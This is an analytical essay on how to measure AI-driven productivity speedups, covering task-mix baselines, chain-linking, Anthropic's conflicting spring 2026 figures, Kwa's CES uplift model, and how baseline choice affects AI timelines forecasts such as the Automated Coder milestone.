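In METR's early 2025 trial, developers do not seem to have changed what they worked on because of AI, so the choice of tasks mattered little. By late 2025, some developers told METR that they were attempting tasks that suited AI agents. Developers in both trials picked their tasks knowing they would have AI for about half of them. METR therefore thinks the mix of tasks probably fell between what people would do with no AI and what they would do with AI always available, which makes it hard to apply the result to either case.

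The gap is largest for what Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code when the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would have taken months by hand and now takes minutes. He had written almost no personal software before, even with earlier AI tools, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little to him compared with the time needed to build them.

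Kwa describes similar code at METR, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He also sets a lower bound on its value. Most people there get less than a 25x speedup on such code and still choose to write it. If they choose sensibly, code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of their ordinary coding, or they would do ordinary coding instead.

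This example shows how much the two speedups can differ. Suppose AI speeds up a researcher's work on designing experiments and writing up results (task A) by 1.2x, and her work on building small tools (task B) by 20x. Before AI, she spent 90% of her time on A and 10% on B. With AI, she splits her time equally between them.

On the old mix, a ten-hour day held nine hours of A and one of B. With AI the same work takes 9 ÷ 1.2 = 7.5 hours plus 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 hours, or 7.55 hours in all. Her speedup is 10 ÷ 7.55, about 1.3x. On the new mix, the day holds five hours of each. Without AI the same work would take 5 × 1.2 = 6 hours plus 5 × 20 = 100 hours, so her speedup is 106 ÷ 10, or 10.6x. In general:

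speedup on the old mix = 1 ÷ (sum over tasks of old time share ÷ speedup)

speedup on the new mix = sum over tasks of new time share × speedup

The new-mix figure is an ordinary average, so one task with a huge speedup can dominate it. The old-mix figure is a harmonic average, which is dominated by the tasks with small speedups. Both are correctly calculated against the no-AI baseline. They differ because the researcher now does 100 times as much of B and a third less of A. Her gain in value is near 1.3x if the extra tools matter little to her research, and near 10.6x if they are worth as much, per hour they would take by hand, as everything else she does.

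A trial that let her use AI on randomly chosen tasks could measure the 1.2x and the 20x very precisely, but it could not determine the speedup in her output, which would still depend on how valuable the tools are.

### Measuring in shorter steps

The disagreement is smaller when the baseline is an older AI. Suppose the older AI sped up task A 1.1x and task B 5x, and she spent 70% of her time on A and 30% on B when she used it. The new AI is then 1.2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.09 times as fast as the older one on A and 20 ÷ 5 = 4 times as fast on B. Ten hours of work on her old mix would take 7 ÷ 1.09 + 3 ÷ 4, or about 7.2 hours, with the new AI, a speedup of 1.4x. Ten hours of work on her present mix would take 5 × 1.09 + 5 × 4, or about 25.5 hours, with the older AI, a speedup of 2.5x.

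| Comparison | Old mix | New mix | Higher figure ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI over no AI, directly | 1.3x | 10.6x | 8.0 |
| Older AI over no AI | 1.2x | 2.3x | 1.9 |
| New AI over older AI | 1.4x | 2.5x | 1.8 |
| Product of the two steps | 1.7x | 5.8x | 3.5 |

The range is narrower because the new AI's advantage over the older one varies less between tasks, from 1.09x to 4x instead of from 1.2x to 20x, and because her time shifts by 20 percentage points between the two periods instead of 40. Apart from any ease in recruiting people, a recent-AI or lagged-AI baseline therefore has the advantage that the figure depends less on the choice between task mixes, which nobody can settle by measurement.

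Multiplying the speedups from the two steps gives a speedup over no AI of between 1.7x and 5.8x. This range is still wide, but proportionally less than half as wide as the range from the direct comparison. Under Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions, the gain in value at each step lies between the old-mix and new-mix figures, so the total gain must lie between the product of the old-mix figures and the product of the new-mix figures.

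Official statisticians do something similar when they measure economic growth. The mix of goods and services a country produces changes over the years, so growth in real output can look very different at 1990 prices than at 2020 prices, especially if computers have become much cheaper and people buy many more of them. Many statistics offices therefore use chain-linking, which compares each year only with the one before, at prices from those two years, and multiplies the yearly changes together. Price indices can also be chain-linked, with a shopping basket that changes at each link.

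For AI, each generation of assistant would be a link. If researchers kept adding links between those in the example, and the speedups and time shares changed smoothly, the old-mix and new-mix products would converge on one number. That number is about 2.7x if, within each step, the shares change linearly and each speedup grows at a constant rate. Estimators could in principle use this method to measure the speedup over no AI without asking anyone in 2026 to work by hand.

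Chaining many short steps introduces errors that can grow as links are added. If each of ten links is 5% too high, perhaps because every survey slightly overstates the latest improvement, the product is 63% too high. Random errors partly cancel, but if ten links have independent errors of about 10% each, the product is still uncertain by around a third.

A chained estimate can also drift from the true speedup when conditions change and then change back. Suppose the company withdraws the new AI, and the researcher returns to the older one and to her 70/30 split. Her true speedup since before the upgrade is then 1x. The old-mix figures are 1.4x for the upgrade and 0.39x for the withdrawal, which multiply to about 0.55x. The new-mix figures are 2.5x and 0.72x, which multiply to about 1.8x. Comparing the two dates directly would have given exactly 1x. Price statisticians see the same problem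 with supermarket prices, which drop for a sale and then rise again. Taking the geometric mean of the old-mix and new-mix figures at every link removes the drift in this example, but not in every longer chain. Linking at major model releases instead of every month also helps, because fewer temporary changes enter the chain.

Chaining is only as accurate as the division of work into tasks. METR illustrates the problem with an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a 5x speedup. The 17% comes from the standard approximation, which multiplies the share by the natural logarithm of the speedup (0.11 × ln 5). But the task categories are broad, such as preparing memos and reports, and the 5x comes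 from the requests people sent to Claude. Within each category, people probably moved towards the requests Claude handles best, so the 5x does not apply to all their old work. An estimator who gives each category one speedup at every link would repeat this error, even if the categories' shares of time never changed.

The bracket can fail if people misjudge AI, because it assumes that they spend more time on a task because AI has made it more worthwhile. In METR's first trial, developers kept using AI for work that it slowed down, believing that it sped them up. METR points out that if such mistakes move enough time to the wrong tasks, the speedup on the new mix of tasks could even fall below the speedup on the old one. A chain built from the time shares of people who make these mistakes would measure precisely how they spend their time, but it would not bound how much AI adds to their work.

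## Why one company's figures for spring 2026 run from under 2x to 8x

In spring 2026 Anthropic published three different figures for the effect of AI on its own work. In *When AI builds itself*, it reported that its engineers were merging 8x as much code per day into the company's shared code base as they used to. The same essay gave the staff's estimate of about 4x. In April, in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall progress below 2x. Kwa quotes the finding as "well short of" a sustained doubling.

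| Figure | What it measures | Compared with | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | Lines of merged code per engineer per day | The same engineers' company in earlier years | Second quarter of 2026 |
| About 4x | Staff's estimate of their own output | No AI | March 2026 |
| Below 2x | Overall pace of AI progress | Progress without AI's contribution | April 2026 |

### How much the baseline explains

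The 8x figure is measured against a historical rate, and the other two against a no-AI baseline. The two baselines are similar in this case because Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code until Claude Code came out in February 2025. Staff did copy snippets from chatbots before then, but for merged code, those years were still close to a no-AI period.

Anthropic's essay compares the present with 2021–2025 in its introduction and with 2024 in a later passage. It also describes lines per engineer as constant from 2021 to 2024, the period Kwa uses, so 2024 alone and 2021–2024 give almost the same baseline. Including 2025 raises the baseline a little, since output had started to climb. If 2025 averaged 1.6 times the earlier level, which is a guess, the 8x would become about 7.1x against the five-year average. It would still be 6.2x if the whole of 2025 had matched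 its final quarter.

Using late 2025 as the baseline changes the figure far more. Kwa gives the level for each of three quarters, and the other columns are calculated from those levels by division.

| Quarter | Over 2021–2024 | Over the last quarter of 2025 | Over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1x | Not given |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.3x | 2.3x |
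| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 3.2x | 1.4x |

All three of Anthropic's figures use a baseline with almost no AI, either a past period or an imagined situation, so most of the gap between them must come from what they measure. A smaller part comes from their dates, since merged code stood at 5.8x, not 8x, in the quarter when Anthropic polled its staff. Reading the 8x as a gain over the AI of the previous winter would overstate that gain by a factor of 2.5.

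### When past output can stand in for work without AI

The 8x figure measures AI's effect on code only if engineers without AI would have kept merging code at the same rate, in the same style and for the same purposes. The record supports the first condition, since the number of lines merged per engineer hardly changed in four years, although the company grew a great deal. The number began to climb when Claude started to run code itself.

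The mix of staff counted may still have changed. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor. Salespeople who start coding with Claude would lower the average unless they write as much code as an engineer does. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise without anyone working faster. Kwa thinks a large effect like this is unlikely. He also points out that the 8x figure is based on total code divided by total contributors, so it doesn't measure the median person's output. A few people who run many AI agents at once could account for much of the increase, so the figure doesn't justify Anthropic's phrase "the typical engineer".

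The purpose of the code has certainly changed somewhat. Anthropic says its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and fix old problems that nobody would otherwise have tackled. A line of code in a customer's settings page also counts as much as a line in a training algorithm, though only the second is likely to improve the next model. Kwa accepts that if the extra code comes mainly from people outside research, Anthropic's research has sped up by less than he estimated.

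Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It argues that the rise still indicates an acceleration, because the company does not reward staff for writing more lines. That removes one motive for padding code, but the amount of code can grow for other reasons. Users of GitHub, a code-hosting platform, made roughly one billion commits in 2025 and by mid-2026 were on pace for 14 billion a year. New users and automated agents contribute to that growth, so few people would conclude that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

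The essay also gives a larger figure, 52x, that is easy to mistake for a speedup of people. It is how many times faster, on average, a small training program ran than the original after Anthropic had Mythos Preview optimise it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x on the same task. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a real-world training speedup.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

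In July, Kwa worked out what 8x as much code would imply for researcher uplift. The conclusion is his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. He starts from the formula given earlier for research output, code^β × other work^(1−β), where β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and leaves other work unchanged, the other work cancels out:

researcher uplift = M^β

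With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa sets at one half for simplicity, though he says he is quite unsure of it. If coding took a third of researchers' time, 8x as much code would give an uplift of exactly 2x, and if it took 70%, the uplift would be about 4.3x.

The result depends much less on how well code can substitute for other work. Code and other work might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They might instead be substitutes, like butter and margarine. Kwa covers both cases with a more general formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Its extra parameter, σ, is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes, and at exactly 1 it gives the simple formula back. If AI makes an hour of coding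 g times as productive, then

researcher uplift U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g, so for each value of σ, Kwa finds the g that would produce 8x as much code. He then calculates the uplift, assuming researchers divide their time optimally.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
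| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Writing 8x as much code then takes a very large speedup per hour of coding, but the extra code is worth little. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more hours coding, so a modest speedup per hour is enough, and the extra code keeps more of its value. These effects nearly cancel. In METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83x for any σ (the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work) from 0.5 to 2.

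The cancellation is partly luck, because it is almost exact only when M is close to e², or about 7.4. If code output reached 20x, the same equations would give anything from 3.4x to 6.0x over the same range of σ. The method will become less reliable as Anthropic's engineers merge more code, unless someone finds out what σ is. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow it down by measuring how its researchers now divide their time. He already doubts any value below 0.5, because it would mean researchers spend less than 17% of their time coding and code more than 23 times as fast.

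So far the calculation treats all code alike. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code for a large training run, where an error is expensive. Kwa assumes that the two kinds of code are complements and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 22.6x speedup on low-stakes code corresponds to 2.8x on high-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, these speedups produce 8x as many lines, but the lines are disproportionately low-stakes and the uplift is 2.49x. For low-stakes shares between 30% and 90%, the uplift ranges from 2.66x down to 2.33x.

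These figures leave out AI's help with reading, planning and writing up results. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83x would rise to about 3.2x. Code output may have passed 10x by the end of June, since the 8x probably covers only the first half of the quarter.

### How the uplift could be lower

Kwa considers the wordiness of AI's code a serious problem. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI. Their finished changes had 1.22x to 2.57x as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval), and Kwa uses 1.83x as a rough central value. Dividing 8x by this leaves 4.4x as much code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

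He doubts that wordiness inflates the 8x figure by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5x, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than their predecessors. Most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x should therefore come from additional code rather than wordier code. A recent baseline helps because it compares two periods of AI-written code. By Kwa's formula, producing 3.2x as much code as in late 2025 means an uplift of about 1.8x since then. The median doubled between Anthropic's two staff surveys of 2026, which suggests a similar increase.

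A late-2025 baseline does not correct for low-value code, which Kwa thinks may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. His model partly accounts for this by assuming that extra code becomes less valuable as people write more of it. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. If they write more code partly because coding with AI is fun, the model overestimates the value of that code. Kwa expects this error to grow with uplift, whereas he considers the effect of wordy code closer to a constant factor.

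His colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. He estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x if AI uses 1.5 times as many lines and about half of the code has very little value. Kwa's formula would then give a researcher uplift of about 1.6x. Rush also worries more about who counts as a contributor, and doubts that any single measure can show what is happening this early in the automation of AI research. Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone probably gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate.

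Rush's adjustment brings the estimate close to those of outside observers. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures team's estimate is similar to Greenblatt's figure of around 1.6x for the gain in labour productivity. Neither estimate is an independent measurement, and Kwa's method has the advantage of starting from something Anthropic counted. But the correction that separates 1.6x from 2.5x is a judgement about how valuable the code is, which line counts don't measure. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by having reviewers compare samples of its code from 2024 and 2026 and remove anything that doesn't contribute to the code's function.

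The staff's figure of 4x is higher than any of these estimates. In the first quarter, when the poll took place, 5.8x as much code implied an uplift of 2.4x by Kwa's formula. For the uplift to reach 4x, either AI would also have had to make researchers' other work about 2.8 times as productive, or coding would have had to fill nearly 80% of their time before AI. The first possibility fits poorly with the passage Kwa quotes, in which Anthropic found that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement. The code data therefore support Anthropic's view that the true figure in March was somewhat lower than 4x.

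### From researcher uplift to overall progress

With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, an uplift of 2.83x on the same compute speeds up R&D by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. Kwa concludes that his estimate and Anthropic's "well short of" 2x probably differ because they measure different things.

His conversion needs one more step before it can be compared with Anthropic's figure, which covers overall progress and so includes the gains from larger training runs. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to the growth of training compute, which AI assistance does not speed up. The speedup in overall progress is then two thirds of the research figure plus one third.

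| Researcher uplift over no AI | Where it comes from | Pace of research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Redwood Research's estimate | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.4x | Kwa's formula, first quarter of 2026 | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 2.83x | Kwa's formula, second quarter of 2026 | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.1x | 1.75x |

Even if the staff were right about the 4x, overall progress would speed up by less than 2x on these assumptions. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly converts a 1.6x speedup in engineering to a 1.15x or 1.2x speedup in AI progress.

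However, the exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. A 4x uplift speeds up overall progress by about 1.3x with an exponent of 0.3, and by about 2.1x with 0.7, which is above the 2x threshold in Anthropic's policy. No published measurement rules out either value, so the conversion is at least as uncertain as the survey.

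Anthropic's own conversion gives staff productivity a much smaller effect on overall progress. Anthropic estimates in the system card that doubling progress through staff productivity would take an uplift of around 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. If progress scales as a single power of uplift, the exponent is about 0.19, and a 4x uplift speeds up progress by only about 1.3x. Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling are far lower.

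| Who | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| Kwa, for the pace of R&D only | 3.5x |
| Redwood Research, for overall progress | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8x |
| Cotra, allowing for ideas that get harder to find | About 10x |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40x |

Diminishing returns explain part of the difference. Redwood Research describes the pace at one moment and doesn't account for faster research using up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic expects diminishing returns, and its threshold requires progress to stay twice as fast, which takes more help from AI than reaching that pace briefly. But Cotra's estimate also allows for this and is still only a quarter of Anthropic's. Redwood Research argues that a true 40x uplift would speed up progress by much more than 2x. Its formula gives over 5x, although Redwood Research trusts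 the formula's exponents only for increases of less than 30x.

The 40x may instead refer to answers on Anthropic's survey, which respondents probably inflate. Redwood Research would accept that reading, and evidence from the autumn allows a rough test of it. When METR found that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9x as fast, users of the best internal model were reporting an uplift of about 12x. The 12x and the 4x are both self-reports by staff, so they should be inflated to a similar degree. That progress nearly doubled when staff reported 12x fits Cotra's estimate better than Anthropic's, even though METR attributed most but not all of the acceleration to AI.

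Kwa also raises the concern that compute keeps growing, which applies whichever exponent is used. Suppose that compute grows 8x over two years while researcher uplift rises to 3.5x. By Kwa's formula, R&D would then be 5.1 times as fast as before, ignoring any increase in the difficulty of research. A no-AI baseline would count only AI's contribution, a 2x speedup, because a company without AI would have the new chips too.

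### Anthropic's finding in April and its later updates

Anthropic based its April finding on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as well as on productivity. It fitted two straight lines to the scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on which of three earlier models marked the point where the lines meet. The range is wide because Anthropic had few models to fit and few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview.

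Much of this range is above 2x, yet Anthropic put AI's effect below 2x. The baseline explains this gap, since both figures concern the pace of overall progress. The slope compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whatever caused the change, while the estimate below 2x counts only the part of the change that AI caused.

To separate the two, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It adds that several contributions by Mythos Preview that were first claimed to be major proved smaller when staff looked into them. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

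Anthropic also argues that the measurement is backward-looking, because any acceleration visible in Mythos Preview's scores would come from the earlier models that helped to build it. METR (2026) makes the same point about capability trends in general, since nobody can observe a gain until a finished model shows it. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic drew the wrong lesson from this. If weaker models had caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one, so the delay would be a reason for more concern. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on the interviews, which are its main evidence that the earlier models caused little of the acceleration.

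In June, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling due to AI. Mythos 5 was about as far above the historical trend as Mythos Preview had been, which Anthropic considered inconsistent with a self-reinforcing acceleration. METR, which tested the model as an outside party, reached a compatible conclusion. In September, in its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI R&D as low because the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers. That rating concerns whether a model can replace people, and a model can speed up a company's research considerably before it can replace them. Later that month, Anthropic gave a speedup of at least 1.5x for Opus 5.5, which is close to what Redwood Research's two-step conversion gives for Kwa's spring estimate.

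## Which baseline a timelines or takeoff model needs

Forecasters use speedup figures like Anthropic's to predict when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards. They extrapolate today's speedup towards a target, or multiply a measured rate of progress by a future speedup. Either calculation is right only if its two numbers use the same baseline.

### How a speedup enters the AI Futures Model

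The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates software research at a leading AI company as a feedback loop. Better AI takes over more of the coding, and later more of the decisions about which experiments to run. The company then improves its algorithms faster, which raises effective compute and leads to better AI. The next milestone after the Automated Coder is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all the company's human researchers because it also matches the best of them at choosing experiments and learning from the results.

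For each level of effective compute, the model calculates the coding uplift over no AI by dividing the combined labour of human engineers and AI agents by that of the engineers alone. To fix the curve of uplift against effective compute, a forecaster has to supply today's uplift, the curve's shape (whether AI takes over coding tasks gradually or nearly all at once), and the capability level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder.

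In December the team estimated that capability level by extrapolating METR's time horizons and guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kwa criticised this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) because one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had already written in the December post that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone ran a high-quality study of it about every six months.

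Nobody has produced such a series. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used the weaker evidence available. It puts today's coding uplift and how fast that uplift is growing into the model, which then gives the capability level of an Automated Coder and so the date it arrives.

The milestone itself has a no-AI baseline. In the December model, an Automated Coder is an AI that could do all of a company's coding, using 5% of the company's compute, as fast as its human engineers could "with no AIs". Engineers working with such an AI would be much more than twice as fast as engineers alone. An AI that only matches people overall would still be far faster at most coding tasks, and people could do the few hard tasks that hold it back.

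### Extrapolating the excess over 1

The August update includes a simple version of the method, in which the excess of coding uplift over 1 doubles at a constant interval until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

time to the target = doubling time × log₂[(target − 1) ÷ (today's uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are 2x today, a 20x target and a five-month doubling time, the same values used in the earlier stylised path. With these, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder at around May 2028.

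His 2x is a compromise between several figures. He treats the 1.04x from METR's late-2025 trial as roughly a lower bound. The highest figure is the 4x from Anthropic's spring poll. He also had a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI R&D labour, which suggests a higher number for coding alone.

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys. According to the AI Futures Project, reported uplift rose from 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. When the team instead used the date on which Anthropic's long-run trend would have reached the same capability, the doubling time was about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt,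 whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

These surveys are a poor basis for a trend. The 1.25x is a median among the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x comes from a broader poll about output, not coding speed. The medians for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which fall in between, were both 2x, so the speedup in excess of 1x quadrupled, then stayed flat, then tripled.

Kokotajlo's 20x target is lower than the full model's median of 32x. The team expects the true figure to be a little lower than the model's because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The choice makes little difference, because a 32x target adds only three or four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters far more, as the months needed to reach 20x show:

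| Today's coding uplift over no AI | Where the figure comes from | Excess doubles every 5 months | Excess doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt's estimate, for all research labour | 24 months | 17 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff poll | 13 months | 9 months |

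The full model's median date is about seven months earlier than the simple formula's result. A reader commenting on the update quoted the AI Futures Project's website as giving a median of October 2027 for Kokotajlo's uplift method, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. The full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over the last coding tasks, and it includes the effect of faster research on effective compute.

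Another reader doubted that a speedup for programmers can show when a company could do without them, since multiplying programmers' output by any amount gives zero if there are no programmers. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. This is plausible, but the reader's worry still applies to the last few tasks. If AI needed supervision for a long time on a small part of the work, uplift could pass 20x while the company still needed people.

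The team also notes that uplift, time horizons and revenue all give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which it finds somewhat encouraging. It acknowledges that it may have subconsciously favored parameters that confirmed its earlier views, although it mostly avoided looking at results while choosing them.

### What a different baseline does to the extrapolation

If a forecaster measures uplift against an older AI that already made research 1.25 times as fast as it would be with no AI, today's 2x becomes 1.6x (2 ÷ 1.25) and the target of 20x becomes 16x. On Kokotajlo's estimates, that older AI is the one from ten months earlier.

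The doubling time changes too, which is easier to miss. Over no AI, the excess is 1 today and will be 2 in five months. Over the older AI, the excess is 0.6 today, and in five months uplift will be 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4x, an excess of 1.4. The excess has more than doubled in the same five months. Its doubling time today is 3.75 months. In general, if the older AI had an excess of b over no AI and present AI has an excess of E, then

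doubling time over the older AI = doubling time over no AI × (1 − b ÷ E)

As E grows, b ÷ E shrinks and the doubling time lengthens towards five months. A forecaster who allows for this gets the same date as before. One who mixes the baselines does not:

| What the forecaster does | Today | Target | Doubling time | Time to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI throughout | 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months |
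| Uses the older AI throughout | 1.6x | 16x | 3.75 months, lengthening towards 5 | 21 months |
| Changes only today's figure | 1.6x | 20x | 5 months | 25 months |
| Changes every figure but keeps the doubling time constant | 1.6x | 16x | 3.75 months | 17 months |

The two mistakes give forecasts eight months apart for the same world. If an AI gave only a 1.05x speedup, as the AI of 2023 may have done, changing only today's figure would delay the forecast by less than a month. A recent baseline therefore caused little error in this kind of extrapolation in 2025, but the error would grow each year as the AI in the baseline became more useful.

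The same arithmetic applies to bias in surveys. Kokotajlo argues that Anthropic's staff probably overstate their uplift, but that this does not affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown. He is right if they overstate the excess over 1x by a constant factor. But if every answer is 1.2 times the true speedup, then the true figures for 1.25x and 4x are 1.04x and 3.3x, and the excess doubled 5.8 times in seven months rather than 3.6. This constant bias would make the trend look slower than it was and today's uplift look higher than it is.

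A speedup's excess over 1 can grow exponentially against only one baseline, and no AI is the most natural candidate. Measured against no AI, a useless system has an excess of zero, so the excess can shrink towards zero as one looks further back. Measured against the AI of some recent date, the excess is zero on that date and negative before it, which no exponential curve can match. Even the no-AI baseline fits the past imperfectly, since METR's first trial found a speedup of 0.84x for the AI of early 2025, which is a negative excess.

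A forecaster could avoid the problem by assuming that the speedup itself grows exponentially, rather than its excess over 1. Changing the baseline then doesn't affect the growth ratio, since 20 ÷ 2 and 16 ÷ 1.6 are both 10. According to the AI Futures Project, the timelines model behind *AI 2027* used this type of rule. When AI was halfway to automating coding in log effective compute, it was also halfway in log uplift. Between 1.1x and 8.5x, this rule gives about 3.1x at the halfway point, whereas exponential growth in the excess gives about 1.9x. The team now considers the old intermediate speedups much too high and attributes about half of the difference to a bug. In the team's judgement, the rule that did not depend on the baseline was the worse description of how AI speeds up research.

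### Counting today's speedup twice

Most models also multiply a measured pace of progress by a future speedup. Suppose AI already makes progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a forecaster expects this multiplier to reach 10 in a few years. The 10x applies to the pace without AI, which is today's pace divided by 1.5, so future progress would be 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7, times as fast as today's. A forecaster who multiplies today's pace by 10 counts the present 1.5x speedup twice.

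The opposite error is also possible, if a forecaster applies a speedup over present AI to a human-only pace:

| Multiplier | Pace it is applied to | Result, relative to today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10x over no AI | Human-only | 6.7x |
| 10x over no AI | Today's | 10x, too fast |
| 6.7x over present AI | Today's | 6.7x |
| 6.7x over present AI | Human-only | 4.4x, too slow |

The same factor of 1.5 affects dates. If a stage of research would take people 36 months without AI, a 10x multiplier relative to no AI shortens it to 3.6 months. If the 36 months came from extrapolating today's AI-assisted pace, the stage would take 5.4 months.

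The error looks much larger in effective compute, because growth compounds. Kwa assumes that AI software efficiency was improving 5x a year in January 2026. If that pace already included a 1.5x speedup from AI, people alone would have achieved about 2.9x a year. Ten times the human-only pace is about 46,000x a year, while ten times the assisted pace is nearly 10 million x a year. The second figure is more than 200 times the first, though neither pace would last, because improvements get harder to find.

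Kwa's own model avoids the mistake. He assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI R&D tasks in January 2026, the same month as his 5x figure. If people spend all their time on the remaining tasks, AI multiplies their labour by 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the automated share, so his range implies an uplift of 1.33x to 2x over no AI. If f rose from a third in January 2026 to 90% later, the uplift over no AI would rise from 1.5x to 10x, and the model would include only the 6.7x increase.

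Double counting would also cause a smaller error in his model, because he treats this labour as extra people working in parallel and gives it a small exponent, about 0.2 in the middle of his range. A 6.7x increase in labour then speeds up research by 1.46x, and the mistaken 10x by 1.58x, a difference of 8%. The error is larger in a model that applies a multiplier directly to overall progress.

### The correction of August 2026

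The AI Futures Project's model had a version of this problem. It treated the present pace of progress as equal to a human-only pace, which is easier to simulate. This affected the forecast indirectly, because the team used that pace to work out how much effective compute a given gain in time horizon requires.

For example, suppose that over a year time horizons doubled four times while effective compute, with AI's help, doubled five times. Each doubling of the horizon then took 1.25 doublings of effective compute. In a human-only simulation, effective compute would have doubled four times, so each doubling of the horizon would appear to take only one. If an Automated Coder needs eight more doublings of the horizon, an estimate based on the simulation would be eight more doublings of effective compute, when the true number is ten.

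The model then forecast progress at the faster pace, which includes AI's help. At five doublings a year, it would complete eight doublings in 1.6 years and ten in two years. The approximation therefore made the Automated Coder arrive too early, as the AI Futures Project explains in its update. The error came from measuring with one pace and forecasting with another. Using the human-only pace for both would have given the right answer in this example, since eight doublings at four a year also take two years.

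Removing it makes the forecast later, by an amount that depends on how much AI was already helping. Other changes offset this delay, and the team's overall forecast moved slightly earlier in August.

### The forecast of November 2026

The team revised its forecast again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress by 1.7x over no AI, because the pace is about 2 times the historical rate with AI's contribution and would be 1.2 times without it.

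Lifland and colleagues also put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's side panel covers only algorithmic progress, about half of the total, so checking their claim against it takes another conversion. A 1.7x speedup in overall progress corresponds to about 2.4x in algorithmic progress, so 2.4x is the number to look up in the panel.

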